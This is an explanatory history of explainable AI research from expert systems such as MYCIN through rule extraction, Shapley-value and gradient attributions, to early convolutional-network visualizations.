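# Explainable AI from 2007 to 2020: the research and the changing meaning of explainability

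## What explaining an AI system meant before 2007

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. The system might recommend a drug or label photographs, and the people might be engineers who maintain it, professionals who act on its advice or members of the public affected by its decisions. Explanations range from a rule in plain English to a coloured map laid over an image. Between 2007 and 2020, XAI grew from the work of a few groups into a large field whose researchers disagreed about what "explainability" meant. In the loosest sense, it is the degree to which people can understand a system.

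Researchers were working on explaining AI systems before the term "explainable AI" came into use. In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI programs were expert systems, which store human specialists' knowledge as written rules and apply those rules to each case. The people who built these systems tried to explain them and ran into several of the same difficulties as later researchers.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

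MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge was a collection of if-then rules obtained from experts. An invented rule of the same kind might read:

*If the infection began in a hospital, and the bacterium is rod-shaped, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the bacterium belongs to family F.*

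The number is a certainty factor. It gives the strength of belief in the conclusion when the conditions definitely hold.

MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To find the family of a bacterium, it tried the rules that could help identify the family, and each condition in a rule became a new goal, which could lead to further rules. If it had no rule for a condition, it prompted the doctor for the answer. Suppose the program has established that the bacterium is rod-shaped, and its next question is whether the infection began in a hospital. If the doctor types WHY, the program prints the goal (finding the family) and the rule it is trying, with the condition already established listed separately from the one still open. A second WHY gives the reason for finding the family, which might be a rule that uses the family to identify the exact species. The doctor can use HOW to ask how the program established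 that the bacterium is rod-shaped. The program then prints the rule that led to that conclusion, or a reminder that the doctor supplied the fact in answer to an earlier question.

MYCIN produced its explanations with simple machinery, two parts of which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Its programmers composed all its rules from a library of 60 basic elements. Each element had an English template with blanks, so the program could translate any rule into English without a separately written description. During a consultation, the program also kept a "history tree" that recorded every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and why any rule had failed. It moved up this tree to answer WHY questions and down it to answer HOW questions.

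Explanation was not a main purpose of MYCIN at first. Its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that the feature began as a debugging command, RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, they realized that showing the rule in English would partly justify to a doctor the question MYCIN was asking. They were further encouraged by a 1973 essay by Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and argued that experts must be able to see the steps and facts behind a deduction in order to correct them. Almost ten years later, the developers surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. The survey is evidence of what doctors wanted, but it doesn't settle whether MYCIN's explanations helped them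 catch mistakes.

MYCIN explained a conclusion by printing the rules that had produced it, so the explanation could differ little from the computation. Researchers later called this close match faithfulness, and it became hard to achieve for other kinds of system.

### Separating the explanation from the trace

MYCIN's explanations accurately reported the rules it used but left out the reasons behind them. This became clear when the Stanford group tried to teach medical students from the rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule base contained neither fact, so a student could not learn them by repeatedly asking WHY. The order of MYCIN's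 questions was equally hard to explain. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so there was often no medical reason for asking one question before another. Even when someone had ordered the conditions inside a rule for a good diagnostic reason, the program had no record of that reason.

Students could not fill the gaps in MYCIN's explanations the way a physician who knew most of the medicine could. MYCIN also could not use earlier dialogue to interpret a question, so every question had to be complete on its own. When its developers reviewed its failures in 1979 and 1980, they found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. One of their responses was a prototype that attached a measure of complexity to each rule and concept and chose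 how much of a causal chain to print according to the user's expertise.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, which suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. They argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning and add information from outside it. Their program Rex therefore treated explanation as a separate problem. According to Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rex took selected cues from the expert system's work on a case and matched them to a separate, more abstract description of the subject. It then searched backwards from the final conclusion for a chain of supported steps and arranged it as a short story from data to conclusion.

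In effect, Rex built a second argument for the same result. That argument might be much easier to follow, but the expert system had not necessarily reached its answer that way. A trace shows the system's actual reasoning but can be harder to follow, so anyone designing an explanation for more than one audience has to decide how much clarity and how much accuracy about the system's reasoning to give up.

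### When models learn from data

A person wrote each MYCIN rule and could, at least in principle, say what it meant, but programs that learn from examples have no such author. A *classifier* is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "disease" or "no disease". It uses *features*, the separate items that describe a case, such as a patient's age or cholesterol level. *Training* adjusts the classifier on examples with known answers, in the hope that it will also do well on new ones.

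A *neural network* is a model made of layers of simple units, joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the connection's weight, adds up the results and a constant of its own, and converts the total *t* to a number in a fixed range. For instance, the function 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>) gives a number between 0 and 1. Training uses the *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how fast the network's error would change as each weight changed. The training program repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

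Training a neural network produces a table of weights. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains why the table is hard to interpret. Many of the units between input and output don't correspond to any concept in the subject being modeled, so it is hard to tell which features matter and even harder to tell how they interact. Baron, in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, used the common name for such a system, a "black box", which covers any model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose way of getting from one to the other they cannot follow. Héder (2023), in *Explainable AI*, traces the term's use in this area to Frank Rosenblatt, who applied it to a single artificial neuron in 1957, and points out that anyone with access to a learned model can inspect every number in it. The term therefore fits a little awkwardly, since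 people can see the numbers but don't understand them.

### Readable models

From the 1980s to the early 2000s, researchers tried to make AI systems understandable in two main ways. Some used only models that people could read, while others trained a neural network and then tried to translate it into a readable form.

An *interpretable model* has a form simple enough for people to read directly. Ryszard Michalski made an early case for such models in 1983 with his "comprehensibility postulate", the principle that a learning program should produce descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might write about the same things.

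The standard example is the decision tree. Craven illustrates it with a made-up tree for heart disease. At the top is a test on the result of an electrocardiogram, and each possible result leads down a different branch. A test further down might be whether cholesterol exceeds 200. Every path ends in a verdict, "disease" or "okay", and the tests along the path are the reason for it. Programs such as C4.5, which was in wide use in the 1990s, grow these trees from data. At each point C4.5 measures how mixed the remaining examples are, using the quantity

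info = −Σ p<sub>j</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>j</sub>,

where p<sub>j</sub> is the share of examples in class *j*. The value is 0 when all the examples belong to one class and 1 when two classes are equally common. In its basic form the method picks the test that lowers this number most, averaged over the resulting branches, and then repeats the procedure inside each branch.

Additive models came from statistics. The prediction is a sum with one term for each feature:

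score = b + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + f<sub>n</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>).

Each function in an additive model can be a curve of any shape, and a reader can plot the curves one at a time to see, for example, how risk rises with age. When all the curves are straight lines and a final step turns the score into a probability, the model is a logistic regression. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) cite logistic regression as a model that analysts can understand well enough to defend to executives, shareholders and regulators. A plain additive model cannot represent an interaction, such as a drug that is dangerous only for older people.

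Models in a readable form can also be hard to read in practice. C4.5, for example, produced a tree with 155 internal tests for recognising the stretches of DNA that code for proteins. For some problems, neural networks predicted better, so people who wanted both accuracy and understanding had to choose between them.

### Extracting rules from a trained network

Rule extraction was an attempt to avoid that choice. Craven defines the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can comprehend and that closely approximates the network's predictions. By the mid-1990s there was enough of this work for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to write a substantial review, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They warned that networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to explain.

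Several existing methods assumed that each hidden unit (a unit between the input and output layers) behaved almost like an on-off switch, and the rule sets they produced were often far too complex to read. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, ignored the units altogether. Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats the network as an oracle, something it can question as often as it likes:

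1. It runs the training examples through the network and labels each one with the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.
2. It starts to grow a decision tree from these labels. Before choosing each test it makes sure that it has at least a set number of examples (1,000 in the experiments). If too few training examples reach that point in the tree, it generates artificial ones that satisfy all the tests above and has the network classify them.
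3. It always expands the most promising point next, scoring each by the share of cases that reach it multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
4. It stops at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal tests.

TREPAN's main advantage over C4.5 is its artificial examples, because C4.5 has fewer examples to learn from as its tree grows deeper. TREPAN's tests can also take the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold", so a single test can combine several conditions.

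Craven and Shavlik measured both accuracy, the share of new cases that a model classifies correctly, and *fidelity*, the share on which the tree gives the same answer as the network.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal tests, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
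| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

The trees copied from networks were more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data, though the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter task. They were less reliable as explanations. On the promoter task, the tree and the network gave different answers in about one case in seven, so the tree's explanation in those cases was for a decision the network did not make. Even when their answers matched, the reasons could have differed. Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility hard to measure, so they counted the tests and symbols in the trees instead. They did not ask people to use the trees.

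TREPAN's output is a *post hoc explanation* because a separate procedure produces it after training, without changing the original model. The method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, which makes it an early example of what researchers now call *model-agnostic* methods, and Craven and Shavlik noted that it could work on other opaque models. The tree is a *global* explanation because it describes the model's behaviour as a whole, whereas a *local* explanation accounts for a single prediction. Héder connects the word "local" with distance in a mathematical space, because an explanation of one output may also hold for nearby inputs. He suspects that "global" caught on merely as the opposite.

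MYCIN's answers about a particular patient were local in this sense, although nobody called them that. Rule extraction put explaining the whole model ahead of explaining single cases. Craven recognised that users in some fields don't need a complete description of a model and only want to know why it classified one example as it did. His solution was still to make the whole model comprehensible and use it to find the reasons for the single case.

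### Where the name XAI came from

Researchers studying learned models seldom used the term "explainable AI" and wrote instead about rule extraction or comprehensibility. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* notes the common complaint that networks offer a low degree of "human comprehensibility". The abbreviation XAI came from work on a computer game for training US Army officers, and it became popular only after DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to name a programme in 2016.

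In the game Full Spectrum Command, the player leads about 120 simulated soldiers through urban combat. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) worried that players could no longer see how their orders led to the soldiers' actions, and might blame the software for their own mistakes. They cited MYCIN as a model. After a mission, the player could replay the battle, click on a soldier and choose from five set questions about the platoon, such as what its mission was or how much ammunition it had left. The program answered by filling in sentence templates from a log of the mission.

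The program used the old method and had the same limits. It could report that a platoon secures the perimeter of a building before assaulting it, but not why, because its programmers had encoded the procedure without its purpose. Early versions also explained the actions of smaller units. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not match army doctrine. A 2003 army study found that 60% of the soldiers who used the game thought it had high training value, but the study did not test the explanations.

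In *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2006), Core, Lane and colleagues, including van Lent, credited the 2004 paper with coining the term and admitted that it had not addressed how the lessons of expert-system explanation applied to simulated soldiers. Their design stored each action's goals, preconditions and effects wherever the simulation made these available. When they connected it to a simulation in which a student negotiates with a virtual doctor, they found errors in the simulation's model of the doctor's actions, much as MYCIN's builders had used the RULE command to find faults in their system.

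## 2007 to 2010: explaining one prediction of any classifier

In 2007 most explanation methods still fitted only one kind of model. Some of the newest dealt with the *support vector machine*, a classifier that compares a new case with stored training examples. It computes

f(x) = α<sub>1</sub>k(x<sub>1</sub>, x) + … + α<sub>n</sub>k(x<sub>n</sub>, x) + b,

where *k* measures how similar the new case *x* is to each training example, the α's are learned weights, and the sign of the total decides the class. The sum can have hundreds of terms. Each term refers to a whole training example, so a reader cannot tell which features mattered. Martens and colleagues (2007) extracted rules from support vector machines, much as others had done with neural networks in the 1990s.

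People who replaced a model with a better one of a different type usually had to replace the explanation method too, and learn to read the new one. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, gave this as a reason to want one method for every classifier. Such a method would also let people compare how two models treat the same case. They knew of only two earlier methods that could explain a single prediction of any classifier, both from 2008. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), colleagues at the University of Ljubljana, described one in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*. Lemaire, Féraud and Voisine (2008) described the other in *Contact personalization using a score understanding method*, and it was first used to manage a telecoms company's customers.

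TREPAN also worked on any classifier, but it described the whole model. A chronology of XAI can reasonably begin with the 2008 methods because they were both local and model-agnostic, as were some of the best-known methods of the next decade. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2010) cites two forerunners of the 2008 methods. In a 1992 thesis, Suermondt left out one piece of evidence at a time from a network of linked probabilities and measured how much the conclusion changed. In a 2007 paper, Lemaire and Féraud varied one input of a neural network at a time to explain single cases.

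### Hiding one feature

Štrumbelj and Kononenko introduce the kind of explanation they wanted with the naive Bayes classifier, which already provides it. This classifier assumes that the features are independent of one another within each class. The evidence from the features therefore multiplies, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(Y<sub>1</sub>|x) / P(Y<sub>0</sub>|x)] = log [P(Y<sub>1</sub>) / P(Y<sub>0</sub>)] + Σ log [P(x<sub>i</sub>|Y<sub>1</sub>) / P(x<sub>i</sub>|Y<sub>0</sub>)].

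The first term on the right is the starting point before the case's features are considered, and each later term belongs to one feature. The example is a passenger on the *Titanic*. Of all passengers in the data, 32% survived, and the model gives this one a 67% chance. Only being female raises this chance, while travelling third class lowers it and being an adult lowers it slightly. An explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction is now called a *feature attribution*. Kononenko believed that doctors often used naive Bayes partly because its predictions could be explained in this way.

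Most classifiers have no such sum inside them. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's method, EXPLAIN, gets its numbers from outside, by hiding one feature and measuring how far the prediction moves. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, gives the basic formula:

contribution of feature *i* = p(y | x) − p(y | x without feature *i*).

The second probability is a problem, because a classifier usually needs a value for every feature. EXPLAIN approximates it by trying each possible value in turn and averaging the predictions, weighted by how common each value is:

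p(y | x without feature *i*) ≈ Σ<sub>s</sub> P(A<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>s</sub>) · p(y | x with A<sub>i</sub> set to a<sub>s</sub>).

Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that a telephone customer with a monthly contract will leave, but a 20% chance if the same customer had a yearly contract. If 60% of customers have monthly contracts and 40% have yearly ones, the prediction with the contract type hidden is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The monthly contract contributes 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. For a numerical feature such as age, EXPLAIN divides the range into intervals and tries the midpoint of each. It can also express the contribution as a difference in log-odds, the scale of the naive Bayes sum, or as a quantity of information.

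Averaging over a feature's values has some justification, because for naive Bayes it gives the same result as deleting the feature from the model. For other classifiers it is an approximation. In *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023) recall that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proved the method exact for naive Bayes, and that Lemaire and Clérot had proposed a similar calculation in 2006.

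The method only requires running the classifier on altered inputs, and it can handle some complicated relationships. Robnik-Šikonja's example is a model that has perfectly learned a parity rule, in which the class is 1 if an odd number of three yes-or-no features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Hiding any one of the three makes both classes equally likely, so the model's confidence falls from 1 to 0.5 and each of the three gets a contribution of 0.5. A fourth, irrelevant feature correctly gets 0.

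Measuring a feature's contribution by hiding only that feature fails even on a simple rule. Štrumbelj and Kononenko imagine asking someone for the result of "1 OR 1", where OR gives 1 if at least one of the two values is 1. If they cover the first value, the person can still answer 1 because the second value is enough, so the first value's contribution is 0. By the same reasoning, the second value's contribution is also 0. The method therefore finds both values irrelevant, although together they are the entire reason for the answer. A similar problem can occur whenever two features carry the same information, such as two test results that are each enough for a diagnosis.

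### Dividing the prediction fairly

To fix this, Štrumbelj and Kononenko hid features in every possible combination. In earlier work, they had done this by retraining the classifier for each set of features. That required access to the training process, which a general method was meant to avoid. In 2010 they kept the classifier fixed and connected the calculation to a result in game theory.

Let N be the set of all *n* features and S any group of them. Let Δ(S) be the average prediction when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary, minus the average prediction when every feature varies. Δ(S) is how much knowing the values in S changes the prediction. In game theory, a *coalitional game* consists of a set of players and a function that gives the worth of every group of players, with the empty group worth 0. Here the feature values are the players and Δ(S) is the worth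 of a group. The task is to divide Δ(N), the total change in the prediction, among the individual features.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that exactly one rule of division satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the worth of the full group.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets 0.
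- **Additivity:** when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

The resulting share is the *Shapley value*:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S) ],

where |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature *i* adds to a group that lacks it. The first is a weight, which is easiest to understand by imagining that someone reveals the feature values one at a time in random order. It is the probability that the features revealed before *i* are exactly those in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction at the moment when feature *i* is revealed.

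The two values in "1 OR 1" can be revealed in only two orders. When both are hidden, three of the four possible pairs give 1, so the expected result is 3/4. Revealing the first value before the second raises this to 1, a change of 1/4. Revealing it after the second changes nothing, since the result is already certain. The first value's share is the average of 1/4 and 0, which is 1/8. The second value also gets 1/8, and the two shares add up to 1/4, the difference between 3/4 and 1.

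The efficiency axiom also corrects the total in the parity example. EXPLAIN's three contributions of 0.5 add up to 1.5, although the prediction rises only from 0.5 to 1. Shapley's rule gives each of the three features 1/6, for a total of 0.5. Štrumbelj and Kononenko valued the axiom because it made contributions comparable across cases and models.

The axioms make the division unique only after someone has chosen what to divide. Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided the change in a probability, and treated all values of a hidden feature as equally likely. In the *Titanic* model, their method would therefore give a child in the ship's crew the same weight as an adult in third class, however rare such a child was. Other choices give different numbers. In 2023, Lemaire and colleagues divided the log-odds of naive Bayes instead, and found that each Shapley value is the feature's own term in the naive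 Bayes sum minus that term's average over the data. Calling the division "fair" means that it satisfies the four axioms, not that the classifier's decision was fair or its baseline sensible.

The repair may matter less in practice than the OR example suggests. Robnik-Šikonja reports that EXPLAIN and the Shapley method, called IME, mostly give similar explanations on real problems, where few features are exactly redundant. He advises comparing them on a sample of cases and using EXPLAIN, which needs less computation, if they agree. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé found similar agreement for naive Bayes. On ten data sets, they compared their Shapley values with the log-odds contributions obtained by removing one feature, and the average rank correlation ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, where 1 means that both methods put the features in the same order. Naive Bayes cannot represent a rule like OR exactly,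 though, so this comparison does not test the cases for which Štrumbelj and Kononenko designed IME.

### Making the calculation affordable

With *n* features there are 2<sup>n</sup> groups, which is over a billion for 30 features, and each Δ(S) is itself an average over many inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimated the Shapley value by random sampling. To find the contribution of feature *i* in a case *x*, their algorithm does the following:

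1. It picks a random order of the features and a random input *y*.
2. It builds two artificial cases. In both, the features that come before *i* in the order take their values from *x*, and those that come after it take theirs from *y*. Feature *i* itself has its value from *x* in one case and from *y* in the other.
3. It runs the classifier on both cases and records the difference between the predictions.
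4. It repeats these steps *m* times and averages the differences.

The average gets closer to the true Shapley value as *m*, the number of samples, grows. The standard statistical formula for the number required is m = Z²σ²/e², where *e* is the permitted error, σ² is the variance of the recorded differences and *Z* is a constant set by the required confidence. Keeping the error below 0.01 in 99% of cases takes about 65,000 samples per feature at the largest possible variance, regardless of the number of features. The highest variance measured for any feature was 0.44, which reduces the number to below 30,000.

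They tested the algorithm on 23 data sets, eight of them artificial, and eight types of model: a decision tree, naive Bayes, a support vector machine, a neural network, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote), logistic regression and two "boosted" models, which combine many simple classifiers trained one after another. On small artificial problems, where they could compute the exact values, about 1,000 samples per feature gave a fairly low error, and more than 10,000 gave results very close to the exact ones. Most explanations took less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. The slowest took more than an hour, for a single prediction of boosted naive Bayes on a data set about irregular heartbeats with 279 features. They pointed out that an explanation involving a hundred or more features would be hard to understand anyway.

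These experiments measured how well the algorithm approximated the Shapley value and how long it took. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used examples to illustrate the method's usefulness. In one, a decision tree and a random forest both correctly classified an animal as a bird. The tree relied on the animal's feathers, while the forest also relied on its two legs and its lack of teeth and hair. In another, they trained a support vector machine on random data, and the contributions showed which meaningless patterns it had learned. They considered this a success because the method was meant to show what a model had learned, whether or not it was true.

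Their last example was a random forest's prediction that a patient's breast cancer would not return. The main reason for the prediction was the low number of lymph nodes containing cancer, and the only important factor against it was the high proportion of removed nodes that contained cancer. Their evidence that such explanations helped anyone is one sentence reporting that oncologists found them very useful. Robnik-Šikonja adds, from a related study of breast cancer, that the oncologists also agreed with the contributions. This agreement is weak evidence, because an explanation that matches what a doctor already believes is plausible but may not be faithful to the model. Neither account reports that the explanations led to better decisions.

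Lundberg and Lee later brought the Shapley value to a far larger audience with SHAP, released in 2017.

### The gradient as an explanation

Baehrens and colleagues, most of them in Berlin, developed a different approach at about the same time. They wrote in their abstract that decision trees were the only method able to explain individual decisions, although they discuss the Ljubljana papers later in the article. Their method explains a case by giving the direction in which a small change to the case would raise the predicted probability fastest.

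The answer is the gradient. When a training program uses a gradient, it asks how the error changes with each weight. Baehrens and colleagues left the weights alone and calculated how the prediction changes with each input feature. If p(x) is the model's probability that case *x* belongs to the positive class, the *explanation vector* of a particular case x<sub>0</sub> is

η(x<sub>0</sub>) = ∇p(x) at x = x<sub>0</sub>,

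a list with one number per feature. A positive number means that a slight increase in the feature would raise the probability, and a larger number, positive or negative, means a stronger effect.

The gradient differs from a Shapley value even for a simple model. Suppose a predicted risk rises by 0.01 with every year of age. The gradient for age is 0.01 for everyone. The Shapley value is 0.01 times the difference between a person's age and the average age, so it is 0 for someone of average age and 0.2 for someone 20 years older. Both are correct, but a chemist who wants to modify a compound would probably prefer the gradient, while a doctor who wants to know why a patient's risk is so high would get more from the Shapley value.

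The gradient requires a smooth probability, which many classifiers don't supply. A support vector machine, for example, may give only a class. In such cases Baehrens and colleagues trained a second classifier to imitate the first. The imitation estimates the probability of a class at *x* by looking at examples nearby:

p̂(c | x) = Σ<sub>i in class c</sub> k(x − x<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>all i</sub> k(x − x<sub>i</sub>),

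where the classes are those assigned by the original classifier and *k* is a bell-shaped function that gives close examples more weight. They chose the width of the bell so that the two classifiers disagreed as rarely as possible, then took the gradient of the imitation. A simple model fitted to imitate a complex one is now called a *surrogate model*, a name that also suits TREPAN's trees.

Choosing the width of the bell meant trading accuracy against informative gradients. A support vector machine's class labels change abruptly at a boundary and are constant everywhere else. A narrow bell copies these labels most accurately, but the gradient is then zero for most cases and explains nothing. A wider bell copies them less accurately but gives every case an arrow towards the other class, while a bell that is too wide produces arrows in the wrong direction. Baehrens and colleagues thought that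 a less exact copy could be more useful in practice.

### Flowers, digits and chemicals

Their smallest test shows why a local explanation can be useful. They trained a classifier to separate one species of iris, *versicolor*, from two others. Petal size mattered most for both of the other species, but the classifier ruled out *versicolor* for some flowers because their petals were too small and for others because their petals were too large. A single ranking of features for the whole model would have hidden this difference.

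Baehrens and colleagues next trained a support vector machine on 100 handwritten digits, each an image of 16 by 16 pixels, to tell a 2 from an 8. The imitation classifier disagreed with it on only 2% of the test images. An explanation vector had one number for each of the 256 pixels, so they could print it as a picture of the strokes to add or erase. The picture for one 2 showed the missing lines that would have completed an 8. They then changed the images step by step in the direction of the vector. Some 2s turned into recognisable 8s, but many 8s never became 2s, and the vectors were less distinct on images the classifier had not trained on. They judged all this by eye. Other researchers soon used the same kind of gradient to draw heatmaps for much larger image-recognition networks.

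Baehrens and colleagues ran their most demanding test on data from drug research. Chemists want to avoid compounds that cause mutations in DNA, and many of these can be identified with a standard laboratory procedure called the Ames test. The data set contained Ames results for 6,512 compounds, each described by counts of 142 small chemical structures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds and tested it on the other 4,512. This type of classifier provides a smooth probability, so they did not need a second model to imitate it. In a random pair of one mutation-causing compound and one harmless one, the classifier would rank the mutation-causing compound as the riskier of the two about 84% of the time.

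They then calculated explanation vectors for all the test compounds and ranked the 142 structures by their average gradient. Chemists already knew that ten of these structures, called *toxicophores*, tend to make a compound cause mutations, and that five others tend to cancel the effect. The model had not received this information. Nine of the ten toxicophores came near the top of the list, with an average rank of 19, and the tenth, which very few compounds contained, ranked 81st. The five protective structures had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

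Steroids are a family of compounds that includes many hormones. A structure called an epoxide usually makes a compound more likely to cause mutations, but for almost all steroids containing one, the gradient was slightly below zero. Glatt and colleagues had described steroids' immunity to this effect in 1983. The explanations also suggested that steroids might be partly immune to a second toxicophore, which Baehrens and colleagues had not seen discussed in the pharmaceutical literature.

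This is better evidence than the digits provide, because the chemistry came from other people's experiments. But it tests the model and the explanation method together, so if the toxicophores had ranked low, either could have been wrong. The gradient is also an approximation here, since a chemist can only add a whole structure to a molecule, not a small fraction of one.

Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that the gradient can fail as an explanation. It is zero where the model is most certain, because the probability peaks there, even if a feature is decisive. They suggested using second derivatives at such points, which can identify the important feature but not whether to raise or lower it. Second derivatives don't help where the probability is flat over a whole region. One unusual training example can also distort the model locally, which affects the gradient more than the prediction.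 They proposed averaging the gradients of neighbouring points to reduce this effect.

### A late step in data analysis

These researchers treated explanation as a step after the main work of data analysis. Štrumbelj and Kononenko listed it under "data postprocessing", together with integrating, filtering and evaluating what a program had learned. An analyst prepared a table, trained a model, checked its accuracy and then explained some of its predictions to a specialist. The table typically had at most a few dozen columns, with headings the specialist understood, such as age or number of lymph nodes, so a bar chart of their contributions made sense to the specialist.

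One goal was to earn the specialist's trust. Štrumbelj and Kononenko noted that doctors were reluctant to use machine learning even when it performed well, and hoped that explanations would help. Robnik-Šikonja later recommended explanations as "ice-breakers" with new users, who are convinced more by a few explanations that match their own understanding than by a report of high accuracy. This may well help get a model into use, but it also means that users could come to trust a model because it repeats their own mistakes.

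In the telecoms industry, a marketing department used explanations to help it keep customers. *Increasing loyalty using predictive modeling in Business-to-Business Telecommunication* (Luciano, Rebaï and Lemaire, 2015) describes how Orange used scores that predict which customers will leave. To decide what to do about a score, staff also need the reasons for it, which can be averages for all customers, averages for a group or reasons for one person. At the individual level, the software was meant to find the features that mattered for a customer and propose an action that might change the outcome.

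## 2012 to 2016: heatmaps for neural networks that recognise images

In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in image recognition by a wide margin. ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs from the web, sorted into thousands of categories by workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The competition used about 1,000 of the categories and 1.3 million training images (*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, 2012). *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each entry could make five guesses per image. AlexNet's five guesses missed the right category for 16.4% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the best entry of a different type, according to Zeiler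 and Fergus (2013) in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*.

Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls this result an "earthquake" for the field. The result gave people who built practical systems a strong reason to use models that nobody had designed to be readable, so any explanation had to come after the model was built.

The inputs were as much of a problem as the weights. The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied took images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers per image. At 1,000 samples per number, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method would have needed about 300 million runs of the network to explain one photograph. The result would also have been hard to read, because a pixel in a given position may belong to a dog's ear in one photograph and to the sky in the next, whereas a column in a medical table always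 holds the same kind of fact.

Researchers got round this with *saliency maps*, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction and show the scores as a heatmap over the image. The viewer then has to work out what the bright region contains and why it might matter.

### Projecting activity back to the image

AlexNet is a *convolutional network*. In its early layers, the program slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. The grid of totals is a *feature map*, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The program then changes negative values to zero, a step called rectification, and in some layers *max pooling* keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later filters work on the feature maps of earlier layers instead of on pixels,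 and the last few layers combine the resulting values into one score per category.

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to help the people who design such networks. They complained that without a clear understanding of how the networks worked, improving them came down to trial and error. Their "deconvnet" starts from a single value in a feature map and works backwards to the pattern in the image that produced it:

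1. It runs the image through the network, picks one value and sets all the others in that layer to zero.
2. It undoes the pooling. Pooling discards the position of each largest value, so the program records these positions on the way up and uses them to put the values back.
3. It changes negative values to zero.
4. It applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the patch it came from.
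5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each lower layer until it reaches the pixels.

The pictures showed edges and corners in the second layer, textures in the third, and dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth. One feature map in the fifth layer responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. Visualizing what single units respond to later became a separate research topic.

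When Zeiler and Fergus inspected AlexNet's first two layers, they found that the first layer's filters covered very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. The second layer contained artificial patterns, which they blamed on the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. They shrank those filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the step to two pixels. With five guesses allowed per image, a single network's error rate fell from 18.2% to 16.5%.

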